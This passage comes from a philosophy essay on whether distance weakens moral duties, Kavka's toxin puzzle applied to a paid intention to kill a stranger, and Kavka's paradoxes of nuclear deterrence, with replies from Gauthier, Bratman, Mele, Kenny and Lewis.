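This makes Unger's cases less damaging to Kamm's view than they first appear. Most people condemn the driver who abandons a man ten miles away, but they might condemn him more if the man were at the roadside, and calling both "seriously wrong" would hide that difference. In the Bungalow Compound, other features, such as the appeals that go to many bungalows every month, may outweigh the children's nearness. Kamm replies to Unger that a factor can matter in one setting and not in another. One well-matched pair of cases in which distance makes a difference is therefore enough to show that it sometimes matters, even if it makes none in a few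 other pairs.

Kamm's argument still depends on our reaction to the two ponds, and Unger could say that we react differently only because the near pond is more conspicuous. Readers who feel a difference can test this by imagining a large screen beside the machine that shows the distant children clearly and live. If the difference disappears, Unger's explanation is probably right, but if it remains, that is some evidence for Kamm.

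The usual debate is also only about the distance between the helper and the stranger. Kamm (2004), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, points out that a helper can be near to or far from other things too. Suppose somebody has left a leaking drum of poison beside the river at the end of your garden, and the poison will reach a village five hundred miles downstream. You are far from the villagers but close to the drum, and many people would think this closeness gives you a special responsibility to stop the leak.

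The philosopher Anna Hartford points out that if nearness strengthens duties, the countries nearest to refugees would have the greatest obligation to help them, though these are not necessarily the countries most able to help. Refugees would also have a reason to make dangerous journeys, since getting closer would strengthen their claim to help. This is a serious problem for the view, but its supporters can reduce it by saying that distant rich countries must pay for much of the help.

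### Distance without its usual companions

Kamm relies on reactions to cases, so it matters whether other people share hers. The effect of distance on these reactions is hard to isolate because the people near us also tend to be our compatriots, we tend to learn about their troubles at first hand, and we can often do more for them. Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tried to separate distance from these other factors in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013). Across five experiments, they found that distance alone did not affect how strongly people thought someone was obliged to help. They supported this with Bayesian statistics, which, unlike an ordinary significance test, can provide evidence that an effect is absent.

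In *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments*, a conference paper from the same year, Nagel and Waldmann (2013) found the same effect as in *On having very long arms*: people can feel a stronger obligation when the helper's means are close to the victim. A Londoner who already has a lorry full of food in Bengal might seem to have less excuse for not helping than one whose lorry is in London. This fits Kamm's point that there is more than one distance to consider, but people may simply assume that a lorry already in Bengal will do more good.

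Nagel and Waldmann also examined separate judgements, in which each person sees one version of a case, and joint judgements, in which people can compare versions. Philosophers nearly always make joint judgements. A person who reads only about a distant pond may not think about distance, but one who also reads about a near pond can see what has changed. That person may then suppress a feeling that seems unfair, or decide that the writer of the case must have changed the distance for a reason.

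Given the five experiments, Kamm cannot assume that most people share her reaction, and without that assumption her pair of ponds gives us little reason to think that distance matters. The experiments do not refute her, though, because people can fail to notice something that matters.

### From rescuing to not killing

If Singer is right, distance does not weaken even the duty to help, so the presser cannot use it as an excuse. Kamm's opposing view offers her little support either, because, as Kamm notes, people do not generally think that the duty not to harm strangers is stronger towards those who are near.

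Distance can weaken the duty to help a stranger without weakening the duty not to kill one. There are always more people in need than anyone can help, so we have to share out the work of helping them. Nearness is one way to do it, much as lifeguards each watch their own stretch of beach. We don't have to share out the duty not to kill, because each of us can avoid killing anyone, near or far, and still have time for other things.

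Nearness also gives you no reason to help someone who doesn't need help. If a child is standing safely on the bank, you have no reason to wade into the pond, however close he is. His need would give you the reason, and nearness could at most strengthen it. The stranger in the button case needs nothing from the presser except to be left alone. Distance may weaken reasons that come from need, and refugees may have to cross a sea to strengthen their claim to help. But the presser's reason not to kill the stranger comes from his right to his own life, which he has wherever he is.

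We can adapt Unger's test with the hundred strangers to killing. Suppose the offerer has wired up two buttons. The left one kills a man in the next room, and the right one kills two people in China. If the presser does nothing, all three will die. If she presses one button, whoever is connected to the other will live. She should press the left button, even if she would find it far harder because she can hear the man through the wall. If there were only one person in China, few of us would say that he should be the one to die because he is farther away.

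Singer discusses J. O. Urmson's suggestion that our strict duties forbid the kinds of behaviour that would make life together in a society intolerable. Singer accepts that this may explain why we condemn killing and stealing but treat aid to foreigners as optional, though he denies that it justifies the difference. Taken alone, however, the explanation would also make it optional to spare foreigners, and so could excuse the presser. A society could get along well even if its members occasionally killed somebody in China for money, provided that China never found out. Since hardly anyone thinks this is permissible, the needs of our own society cannot be the whole basis of our duty not to kill.

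Singer's argument also doesn't require anyone to press the button and send the $50,000 to Bengal. He says we must prevent harm unless we would sacrifice something comparable, and he counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" as a possible sacrifice. Someone who thinks killing an innocent person is wrong in itself can accept all four steps of his argument and still refuse the offer.

Distance could matter in the countdown variant, where the offerer pays someone to let the stranger die. If Kamm is right, that person's duty to press the button that stops the machine might be a little weaker if the stranger is in China rather than next door. The duty would still be strong, because he can save a life by moving a finger and would lose only a payment for letting someone die. If the machine is in his kitchen, he is also as close to the threat as anyone could be.

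Distance might reduce someone's blame for ignoring a need, but it does not excuse the presser, because the offerer has told her that somebody will die. Unger concedes that decent people find it hard to ignore someone's need when doing so obviously conflicts with their values, and all too easy when they see no conflict. He allows that this difference can matter when we decide whom to praise or condemn. It helps explain why we don't regard everyone who ignores UNICEF's letters as a monster. The presser may try not to dwell on the death she will cause, and may even reflect that about sixty million people die every year anyway, but this is futility thinking applied to murder.

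### Profiting from remote harm through trade

A more uncomfortable argument in the presser's favour is that people in rich countries already profit from harm to strangers, which is why Ginzburg thought world trade had made the mandarin story partly true. A man who buys a cheap shirt may know that its makers work in a dangerous factory. He gains a little money and never sees the workers, and his neighbours do not call him a murderer. It is fair to ask why Norma is guilty if he is innocent.

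The comparison cannot show that pressing is permissible. If buying the shirt were like pressing the button, people ought to stop buying such shirts. The neighbours' lack of concern is poor evidence that the buyer is innocent. Unger imagines an abolitionist talking to an ordinary slaveholder before the American Civil War. The slaveholder and his neighbours see nothing wrong with slavery, but they would be shocked if a man knocked somebody out for refusing to drink to his favourite county in Virginia, even though keeping slaves was far worse.

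But buying the shirt is much less likely to kill someone than pressing the button. Suppose that one worker dies in a preventable fire for every ten million shirts the factory makes, and that the owner saves each buyer a dollar by not putting in proper fire exits. Buying one shirt then carries about the same risk of killing someone as an eight-mile drive. If Norma believes Mr. Steward, she must think that pressing the button is certain to kill someone. Saving a dollar may still be a poor reason to buy from such a factory, and a chain of shops that orders ten million shirts from it should expect a death.

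The factory could also provide what the buyer wants without killing anyone. With proper exits, the same shirt would cost him a dollar more. The workers are paid, and some of them might be worse off if he bought his shirts elsewhere. This gives him a reason to demand better exits before he demands that the factory close, though it doesn't excuse the owner for neglecting the workers' safety. Mr. Steward's button, by contrast, has no safer version, and the stranger gets nothing from the arrangement.

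The buyer can say in his defence that he does not want anyone to die and has little reason to think his purchase will kill anyone. It matters less that the owner's decisions come between the buyer and the fire. If Blomberg is right that one person's blame does not reduce another's, the buyer cannot clear himself by blaming the owner.

He would lose that defence if he knew more. Suppose a jeweller orders a ruby from a mine on another continent. The owner warns him that the only way to get it is to send a miner into a flooding shaft without telling the miner of the danger, and that the miner will die. If the jeweller confirms the order, he is as guilty as Norma.

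## Kavka's billionaire: being paid to intend to press

The jeweller who confirms his order and the presser who pushes the button both do something that kills. In the paid intention case, the presser can collect her money without touching the box, because the offerer pays her for what she intends at midnight. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a similar offer with a mild poison in place of the button, and argues that the money is much harder to win than it looks.

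### The offer

An eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of you and offers you a deal:

- If you drink the toxin, you will be painfully ill for a day, but it will not threaten your life or do you any lasting harm.
- He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon.
- You need not drink it. If you succeed, the money will be in your bank account hours before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind.
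- A brain scanner will establish at midnight whether you have the intention, and you have no doubt that it works.

You sign at once, meaning to take the money and not drink the toxin. Then you realise that if you still plan this at midnight, you will not intend to drink, and the scanner will detect no intention. Perhaps you will have to drink the toxin after all, which would be worth it for a million dollars. But drinking it cannot earn you the money, because you will either have the money or not before you drink tomorrow afternoon. So you decide to form the intention tonight and drop it after midnight. This fails too, because a person who plans not to drink does not intend to drink and, Kavka says, at most intends to intend to.

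Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests giving yourself a separate reason to drink. If you don't drink, a signed agreement could hand everything you own to your least favourite political party, or a hitman you have hired could kill you. The contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the inconvenient facts. A promise to yourself would help only if you were one of those strange people who never release themselves from one. You look for evidence that earlier winners all drank the toxin, but your nephew, a private investigator, finds that nobody has had the offer before. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and mutter "I will drink that toxin".

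Kavka concludes that intentions rest on reasons to act. He thinks an intention is a disposition to do something because of what you value in the act or its consequences. You value nothing about drinking the toxin, and you have a good reason to avoid it, so you cannot intend to drink it. If an intention were instead an order that you gave yourself, you would only need to give the order at midnight.

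Kavka also concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. We seldom notice this, because a reason to intend something is normally also a reason to do it. A toothache, for example, gives a woman a reason both to intend to see the dentist on Tuesday and to go. The billionaire gives you an excellent reason to intend to drink but none to drink. Kavka compares this with belief. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that London is in France, you could say that it is, but the offer would not be evidence that it is.

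Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Nothing you do tomorrow afternoon can affect whether you get the money.
2. So tomorrow afternoon you will have no good reason to drink the toxin, and a substantial reason not to.
3. You know this tonight.
4. You cannot intend to do something if you know that you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
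5. So you cannot intend tonight to drink the toxin.

### Gauthier's case for drinking

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) denies the second step. He thinks you can form the intention, and that once you have won the money by forming it, you should drink the toxin.

Gauthier's argument begins with two farmers, an example he adapts from Hume. Their crops ripen a week apart, and each would do better if they harvested together. The farmer whose crops ripen first can get help only by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will help in return. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has been helped, he will gain nothing by returning the help. If he always does whatever will benefit him most from then on, he cannot give the assurance sincerely. The neighbour sees this and doesn't help, so both do worse. Gauthier thinks something must be wrong with an account of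 rationality on which rational farmers do worse than they need to.

On Gauthier's account, it is rational to commit yourself to an act, and then to carry it out, if you can expect doing both to leave you better off than making no commitment. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so the plan to drink passes this test. Gauthier also supposes that the billionaire would accept your intention as genuine if you spent the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that would release the toxin at eight in the morning. A million dollars would make this worth it, so it must be even better to make up your mind to drink the toxin and avoid the bad night. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

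Levy accepts that intending to drink and then drinking is better for you than not intending to drink at all, but he denies that this makes it rational to drink. Once you have the money, you are plainly better off not drinking, because drinking would make you ill. Gauthier would answer that we should judge the drinking as part of the whole course of action. Levy replies that Gauthier ranks whole courses by their results, so he needs a reason for not ranking single acts the same way.

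Gauthier's reason for drinking the toxin is that people who judge each act separately never get the million dollars. But this shows only that it pays to be someone who would drink. Gauthier agrees that a false belief can benefit the person who holds it, and a disposition can likewise benefit someone even though some of the acts it leads to are foolish. Levy calls this rational irrationality, and he seems to be right that drinking the toxin tomorrow afternoon would be one of those foolish acts.

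He also considers the argument that forming the intention amounts to making yourself a promise. He thinks a promise to yourself for the sake of getting rich creates at most a practical obligation, and that the prospect of a day's pain outweighs it.

### Bratman on regret

Most people keep some resolutions after they have stopped wanting to. Bratman (2009), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, emphasises how much we rely on settling things in advance to organise our own lives and to coordinate with others. He needs to explain why it can be rational to keep a resolution despite temptation, without implying that you should drink the toxin.

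Bratman allows that you can consider the benefits of having an intention, provided you also expect it to be rational to carry the intention out. He calls this the linking principle. To decide when carrying it out is rational, he adds a condition about regret. As given in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the condition is that you would both be glad at the end if you stuck to your resolution and be sorry if you abandoned it.

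Suppose a man decides at breakfast to have only one glass of wine with dinner, but at dinner he wants a second. He has reason to hold out, because in the morning he will be glad if he did and regret it if he didn't. Someone who drank the toxin would not be glad afterwards, because she would know she had suffered a day of pain for nothing. Since she can foresee this before midnight, she cannot rationally form the intention to drink it.

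Gauthier asks whether you are better off than if you had never made the plan, while Bratman asks whether you will be glad you carried it out when you could have dropped it. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, finds the appeal to regret particularly compelling, and it fits what most of us think about the wine and the toxin. This appeal explains why a rational person cannot win, but it leaves open whether a less rational one could.

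### Ted, who can win the money

In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) attacks the fourth step by describing Ted, who can win. Whenever a liquid toxin is nearby, Ted ends up drinking it. At first he mistook toxins for water or iced tea. When he became more careful, he started drinking them in his sleep. He now knows that an evil genius will make sure he drinks any toxin that would not kill him. He can control only whether he drinks it intentionally. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up, which he does only for a reason.

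When the billionaire arrives, Ted reasons that he will be ill anyway, so he might as well intend to drink the toxin and get the money. He knows that drinking it will bring him nothing, but he has no reason to abandon the intention, since he would drink the toxin regardless. Mele concludes that an intention does not have to be based on a reason to act. The rest of us fail to form the intention because we are convinced that, when the time comes, we will not even try to drink.

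Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, accepts that Ted can win but looks for an explanation more basic than our beliefs about trying. He distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an act, from motivating reasons, which explain it. Weak-willed people and people who pursue something because it is bad often intend to do what they know they cannot justify. So the fourth step is false if "good reason" means a justification. He replaces it with the claim that you cannot intend to do something later if you believe you will then have no motive that could explain your doing it intentionally. When you imagine drinking the toxin with the money already in the bank, you cannot say why you would be doing it.

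Ted's answer is supposed to be that he formed the intention and has no reason to revoke it. Rudy-Hiller admits that this is hard to accept. Mele himself points out that if you ask him why he switched on his computer and he says "Because I intended to", you learn that it was no accident, but not why he did it. Rudy-Hiller replies that people sometimes act from wilfulness, merely because they have decided to. That is true, though Ted may not be the best example. Mele and Rudy-Hiller agree that ordinary people in ordinary circumstances will not get the million dollars.

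### What people say about such intentions

Non-philosophers may be more willing than philosophers to accept that someone can form the intention. Buckwalter and Turri (2024) ran three experiments based on the puzzle in *Toxic intentions*. Participants denied that a man had a good reason to drink a toxic chemical, but still judged that he voluntarily intended to drink it. The researchers concluded that we control our intentions, in the ordinary sense of the word, as much as our decisions.

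*Impossible Intentions* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2021) asked whether someone can intend to do what she believes is impossible. In the first experiment, 540 American adults each read one of five short stories. In one, a captured soldier named Arnold believes that brain chemistry makes it impossible to withstand a certain kind of torture, but says that he will withstand it anyway. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the character intended to do the thing averaged 5.25 when the character thought it impossible and 6.32 when the character thought it possible.

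In the next experiment, a physicist named Sabrina says that a proof is impossible but that she will solve it. When participants had to choose between "does intend" and "does not intend", 94% said that she did intend to solve it. Other participants had to choose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", and only 46% said that she actually did. When a third experiment added that Sabrina cancels all her other work to concentrate on the proof, the figure rose to 82%.

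These results do not show that anyone could win the billionaire's money. Arnold and Sabrina have excellent reasons to try, while Kavka's drinker has none. Participants had to go by what the characters said and did, whereas the billionaire has a scanner. The fall from 94% to 46% suggests that many people use "intends" loosely until someone reminds them that a person can fool herself. Buckwalter and colleagues point out that even if such intentions are possible, we may not be able to form them commonly.

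In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) suggests trying the offer on real people with a lie detector. As far as he knows, nobody has done it.

### The button in place of the toxin

In the paid intention case, suppose the prize for intending to press the button tomorrow afternoon is also a million dollars, paid just after midnight. Pressing the button will bring the presser nothing more. She must believe that pressing it will kill a stranger, because otherwise someone who thought the box was a toy could intend to press it out of curiosity. Kavka, Gauthier and the others do not discuss this offer, but we can apply their arguments to it.

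In the toxin puzzle, Levy compares intending and drinking, not intending, and intending and then refraining. With the button, the three plans have these results:

| Plan | The presser's money | The stranger | Can she adopt it as a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend to press, and press | $1 million | Dies | Only if she is prepared to kill |
| Do not intend to press | Nothing | Lives | Yes |
| Intend to press, then refrain | $1 million | Lives | No |

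Nearly everyone would like the third result. It could happen, but the presser cannot aim at it, because if she goes to bed expecting to spare the stranger, she does not intend to press. For the same reason, you could not plan to intend to drink and then leave the vial alone.

That leaves the first plan as her only way to aim at the money. Gauthier's test is whether she can expect to be better off with both the money and the killing than with neither. In the toxin puzzle, almost everyone would be better off, because a million dollars is worth a day's illness. With the button, the answer depends on what she values. Gauthier does not assume that people care only about themselves, so the presser may count the stranger's death as a loss. The plan passes if she would accept his death in exchange for the million. If she would rather go without the money, the plan fails and she cannot sincerely commit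 herself to it, so Gauthier's way of getting the money works only for someone willing to kill for it.

His argument about the couch makes this clearer. The equivalent would be for the presser to fix a weight above the button tonight, with a time lock that will drop it tomorrow afternoon and can't be stopped. If she did that and the stranger died, she would have murdered him. By Gauthier's reasoning, anyone willing to set up the weight for a million dollars should find it simpler to make up her mind to press. That may well be so, but it shows only how similar making up her mind would be to setting the weight.

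Gauthier says that his essay is about rationality, not morality, so he would not have to say that she is morally permitted to press. Even so, it is strange to think that reason could support pressing. Norma killed to get $50,000, whereas this presser would kill when the money was already in her account. The best reason she could give the stranger is that she would not have become rich unless she had been the kind of person who would press, and he could reasonably reply that she already has the money.

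Bratman's condition gives the more sensible result that the presser has no good reason to carry out the plan. If she has any conscience, she would regret having pressed. Even if she has none, she would have nothing to be glad about, since the money was hers either way.

### Who could collect

Intending to press the button should be even harder for most people than intending to drink the toxin, because they have no reason to do either and a much better reason not to press. But Kavka says only that you cannot intend to do something without a reason "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act". Everyone has a reason not to drink the toxin, because it hurts the person who drinks it, while pressing the button hurts only the stranger.

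A presser who does not care whether the stranger lives, and is sure that nobody will find out, sees no reason to press tomorrow and no reason not to. She is like a shopper choosing between two identical tins of soup, who can simply pick one. Mele thinks that when people have to pick between equally good options, something outside the options, such as a coin toss, can settle it. He uses this to explain how the million dollars can settle whether Ted drinks the toxin intentionally. The money could settle the callous presser's choice in the same way. She would pick pressing, have no reason to change her mind, and collect the million dollars.

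A person who would enjoy killing the stranger could also win the money, since she has another reason to press. On Rudy-Hiller's account, someone might also win if she expected to press out of spite or stubbornness, even though she knew that neither would justify it. She needs a motive that could bring her to kill him.

If the scanner is reliable and the person making the offer pays honestly, payment is strong evidence that the recipient was prepared at midnight to kill. A decent person could repeat "I will press that button" all evening without intending to do it, and would get nothing.

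It is not quite proof, because a presser might resemble Ted. Suppose that she walks in her sleep and has good grounds for believing that she will press the button tomorrow afternoon during her nap, whatever she does to prevent it. If she can press it either asleep or awake, and the stranger will die at the same moment either way, she may be able to intend to press it awake. The payment would not show that she would kill someone whom she could have spared. (A better person in her position would spend the evening trying to break the box.)

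### The presser who repents

Suppose another presser, with no such affliction, sincerely intends at midnight to press the button, and the scanner detects it. In the morning she has a million dollars. Over breakfast she thinks about the stranger, perhaps properly for the first time, and decides to let him live. She has the money and the stranger lives, which is what everyone wanted from the start, but this was possible only because she was not counting on it. If she had gone to bed relying on her conscience to stop her, she would not have intended to press the button and would not have won the money.

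It is less clear what she could have expected without relying on it. She might have thought that she would probably lose her nerve. Mele mentions a proposal that people cannot intend to do something they believe they probably will not do. If that is right, she did not intend to press. But Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Buckwalter and colleagues quote, thought that someone could be as certain as possible of breaking down under torture and still be determined not to. A presser who was determined to kill the stranger but worried that her nerve might fail would be in a similar position, and it seems natural to say that she intended to kill him. It seems much less natural to say so if she hoped that her nerve would fail.

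Her change of mind does not alter what the payment showed about her at midnight, but it may show that she has since become a better person, depending on why she changed it. One person might decide not to press because she realizes she had no right to trade the stranger's life for money. Another might decide not to because she already has the money and sees no reason to press. The second has shown only that she will not kill without being paid for it. If she were offered another million dollars the next evening, this time for pressing the button, she might well accept.

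Gauthier could approve of the first presser's change of mind, since he thinks people can reasonably revise their plans when their values change. But the only thing that has changed about the second presser is her bank balance, and it changed exactly as she expected. By his test, she would be irrational not to kill the stranger. This is a good reason to prefer Bratman's view or Levy's, on which the money already in her account gives her no reason to press.

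Whether she did wrong by forming the intention, and whether the law could punish her for it, are separate questions.

### A scanner that errs one time in five

Kavka's scanner never makes mistakes, but Wapner works out what happens if the billionaire has to use a lie detector that sometimes does. You tell him whether you intend to drink, and he pays if the machine indicates that you do intend to. Wapner puts the accuracy of current lie detection at roughly 70% to 80%, so a machine that is wrong one time in five is about as good as the real ones.

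Suppose that the offerer uses such a machine, that it errs equally often with liars and with honest people, and that the prize is a million dollars. A person who sincerely intends to press has an 80% chance of getting the money, so her expected payment is $800,000. A bluffer, who says she will press but does not intend to, gets the money only if the machine errs, so her expected payment is $200,000.

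| What the presser does | Chance of payment | Expected payment | Deaths if a hundred people do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerely intends to press, and presses | 80% | $800,000 | 100 |
| Sincerely intends to press, then repents | 80% | $800,000 | 0 |
| Says she will press, but does not intend to | 20% | $200,000 | 0 |
| Says truthfully that she will not press | 20% | $200,000 | 0 |

The last row follows from Wapner's rules, though it looks odd. The machine misclassifies one honest refusal in five as a lie, and the offerer then pays. So a presser can have a chance of the money without killing anyone or bluffing.

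Wapner subtracts the cost of drinking the toxin from the sincere intender's expected payment. With the button, we can subtract the smallest sum for which the presser would kill the stranger. If that sum is $800,000 and the scanner is perfect, the first plan, intending to press and then pressing, is worth $200,000 to her, and bluffing is worth nothing. With the faulty machine, these values are reversed, and the first plan beats bluffing only for someone who would kill for less than $600,000.

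The presser cannot learn from these calculations how to form the intention. Wapner calculates that one should intend to drink the toxin, but concludes that a rational person cannot form that intention, because she knows that she will not drink it. A decent presser has the same difficulty. She can work out that people who sincerely intend to press get four times as much money as bluffers, and still be unable to intend it herself.

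The machine's mistakes also make the payment much weaker evidence of a readiness to kill. Suppose the offerer visits a hundred people, ten of whom sincerely intend to press. On average he will pay eight of those ten and eighteen of the other ninety. Only eight of the twenty-six people with a million dollars would have intended to kill anyone, so a neighbour who knew only that someone had the money should think she probably had no such intention.

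## Nuclear deterrence and the Devil's bargain: whether a wicked intention can be right to form

A presser who wins the million dollars and then spares the stranger has harmed nobody. If she did anything wrong, it was intending to kill. Five years before the toxin puzzle, Kavka had argued that it can be right to intend something wicked.

### The wrongful intentions principle

The wrongful intentions principle is the claim that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, gave it the name. He thought it so obvious that philosophers hardly ever bother to argue for it, though he found it at least implicit in Aquinas, Kant, Bentham and several others. He suggested three reasons why it seems so obvious:

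1. A man who plans a murder, and fails only because his victim has a fatal heart attack first, seems just as bad as a murderer.
2. Someone who intends to do wrong and then changes his mind seems to have corrected a moral failing, so there must have been a failing to correct.
3. We often treat an intention as the beginning of the act, and so give it the same moral status as the act.

The cases of the heart attack and the change of mind mainly suggest that the would-be murderer is a bad man. That does not quite show that he did wrong when he decided to kill. We seldom need to separate the two judgments, because an intention usually matters only for the act it leads to.

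The principle also seems to cover conditional intentions. Suppose a man resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again, and the neighbour happens to stay polite. Kavka thinks the man is as bad, or nearly as bad, as if he had heard the insult and committed the murder.

### A massacre that only an intention can prevent

Kavka's counterexample involves a country, N, whose only reliable way to prevent a nuclear attack by a rival is to threaten retaliation. The threat will work if N means it, but spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong because it would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery, and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

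He calls this a special deterrent situation. A defender is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes that:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
2. The intention would very probably prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence or less.
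4. If the offence occurred, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

In his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka replaced the comparison of harms with a stricter test, under which a utilitarian weighing of harms and probabilities must substantially favour having the intention.

He does not assume that utilitarianism is true. He assumes only that we should do the most useful thing when an enormous amount is at stake, and he restricts even this to cases that meet three further requirements:

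- The agent is preventing great harm, not merely producing benefits.
- People will probably suffer serious injustice if she does not act.
- Acting carries at most a small risk that she will do something "inherently evil", such as deliberately killing the innocent.

N's situation meets all three. N should therefore form the intention to retaliate, even though carrying it out would be wrong, so the wrongful intentions principle is false.

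Kavka thinks the principle goes wrong by judging an intention entirely by the act intended. N's intention has what he calls autonomous effects, because it frightens N's rival whether or not N ever fires a missile. He also calls the intention "self-stultifying" because, if it works as N wants, N will never have occasion to retaliate.

James Sterba objected that a gunman who threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money also hopes he will not have to shoot, and can be fairly sure he won't, yet his intention is still wrong. Kavka agrees, but replies that this gunman is not preventing an injustice. He then changes the example so that you stole the money from the gunman, who needs it back at once for an operation to save his child's life. Kavka says it is no longer clear that it would be wrong for this gunman to form the intention. The revised gunman is a weaker example than N, because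 he threatens one life to save one, and Kavka meant his assumption for cases with far more at stake.

### Three paradoxes

Kavka draws three paradoxical conclusions from N's situation:

1. It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
2. There can be a right action that some people are able to perform but that a rational and morally good person is not.
3. It can be right for a rational and morally good person to try to corrupt herself.

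The second conclusion rests on the same idea as the toxin puzzle, that a rational person cannot intend what she sees conclusive reasons not to do. A good leader could not form the intention that protects N, though a vengeful one could. This contradicts the natural belief that the right act is whatever a good person would do.

A good leader who accepts all this must try to become worse. She might re-educate herself to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka compares her with a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Thomas Nagel had called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, because a person who does what is justified keeps her integrity. Kavka answers that she can also lose it by starting, for good reasons, a process that she expects to make her a worse person later.

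He imagines three people in this position. The first refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, and we suspect him of caring too much about his own purity. The second succeeds in corrupting herself, and we admire the person she used to be, though we wonder how good she was if corruption came so easily. The third tries as hard as he can to corrupt himself and fails. We are inclined to admire him the most, even though the other two do what they set out to do.

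Conversely, it may be wrong for someone who is already partly corrupt to reform if her wicked intention protects millions of people.

In a footnote, Kavka credits Donald Regan with a shorter argument for the conclusion about self-corruption. In it, a villain credibly threatens to kill a great many hostages unless a certain good man corrupts himself. This is the article's closest case to being paid to form an intention, because the villain wants the man's character to change and there is no enemy to deter.

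### Kenny, Gauthier and Lewis

We cannot consistently believe that retaliating would be wrong, that it is permissible for N to intend to retaliate, and that it is always wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. According to Kavka, the American Catholic bishops appeared to endorse all three claims in their 1983 letter on nuclear weapons.

The British philosopher Anthony Kenny keeps the principle and condemns the intention. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny (1985) says the principle is difficult to deny and is not just a quirk of Catholic theology. He does not think that every form of deterrence violates it. A country could consistently keep nuclear weapons that it was resolved never to use, since retaliation cannot make a deterrent work once it has failed. But an enemy who knew of this resolve might not be deterred. Kavka objects that Kenny merely repeats the principle and gives no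 other support for thinking that any risk of carrying out a wrongful intention makes it wrong to form. The objection is fair, but the principle is plausible enough that Kavka also has to give a reason for abandoning it.

Gauthier defended retaliation in a 1984 paper about rationality. As MacIntosh explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier argued that it is rational to form the intention to retaliate because doing so best serves a nation's aims. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so retaliating must be rational too. Mark Vorobej objects that the best policy before an attack is to be ready to retaliate, but the best policy afterwards is not to. Retaliating is then irrational, and if nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, intending to retaliate was irrational too.

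Gauthier later changed his mind about threats. According to a later article by MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1994 theory, which he applied to the toxin puzzle, covers only assurances. The paid intention is more like an assurance than a threat, because a callous presser who collects a million dollars and then kills is still better off, by her own standards, than if she had turned the offer down. But if N's threat fails and it retaliates, N may well be worse off than if it had never made the threat.

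Gauthier's argument looks worse if we apply it to morality, which he did not do. Suppose the presser gives her million dollars to a charity, which uses it to save a thousand people. If it was right to intend to press, and if that makes it right to press, she may now kill the stranger even though the thousand are already safe. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, does reason from threat to act in moral cases, but he avoids this kind of result by condemning the threat. He asks whether we could justify it to the people it endangers, and doubts that N could justify it to civilians who have no part in the attack.

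In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis (1984) holds that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so we can approve of the first and condemn the second without contradicting ourselves. In his view, an officer who forms the intention is protecting his country in the best way possible, but is then prepared to massacre people purely for revenge, most of them the enemy government's own victims. Lewis calls such a person "a strange mixture of good and evil" and thinks that only a God who had to send the whole man to heaven or hell would need a simpler verdict.

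This seems right. We sometimes have to make decisions about a person as a whole, such as whether to leave her alone with a button. But that decision depends on what she is likely to do next, and an overall moral verdict on her would not help us make it.

### The Devil's bargain

Lewis compares Kavka's paradox with a puzzle for Christians. The Devil offers to see to the salvation of seven people who otherwise would not have a very good chance of it, in exchange for your soul. On the Christian view, nothing is more valuable than salvation, so you would be making the greatest possible sacrifice to give others the greatest possible gift. But you would also be damned. You would hate God and be as despicable as everyone else in hell, not an innocent person suffering there. It seems that you would be both a hero and a damned soul.

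Lewis thinks a Christian should draw no conclusion from this, because the case is "completely bogus". Christians believe that God offers salvation to everyone and that each person is free to accept or decline it, so the Devil cannot sell it. The philosopher Robert Adams pointed out to Lewis that the Devil could still offer a fraudulent bargain. A man who fell for it would be gullible, and he would lack faith, since he was ready to believe that God lets the Devil trade in souls.

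Lewis thinks Kavka's paradox is bogus as a guide to real nuclear policy. It requires leaders who know, after an attack, that retaliation can achieve nothing except revenge. A real president would know that there had been many explosions, and probably roughly where some of them were, but not how much of the country would survive or whether a counterattack might stop the war. He would face a terrible decision under uncertainty, but never a plain choice to massacre people for no purpose.

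Lewis also denies that deterrence needs a wicked intention. He thinks a country with a huge arsenal frightens its enemies enough if it intends to retaliate only when, and only as far as, retaliation would be right. Officers who intend anything worse are dangerous and should lose their posts. But there is no paradox, because deterrence didn't need their intention, so it was wrong to form it.

Kavka and Kenny both suspected that an unstated threat of all-out revenge must still lie behind the milder one. Lewis's reply is partly a guess about what frightens governments, and he may be too confident in it. His point about what a president could know is harder to dispute.

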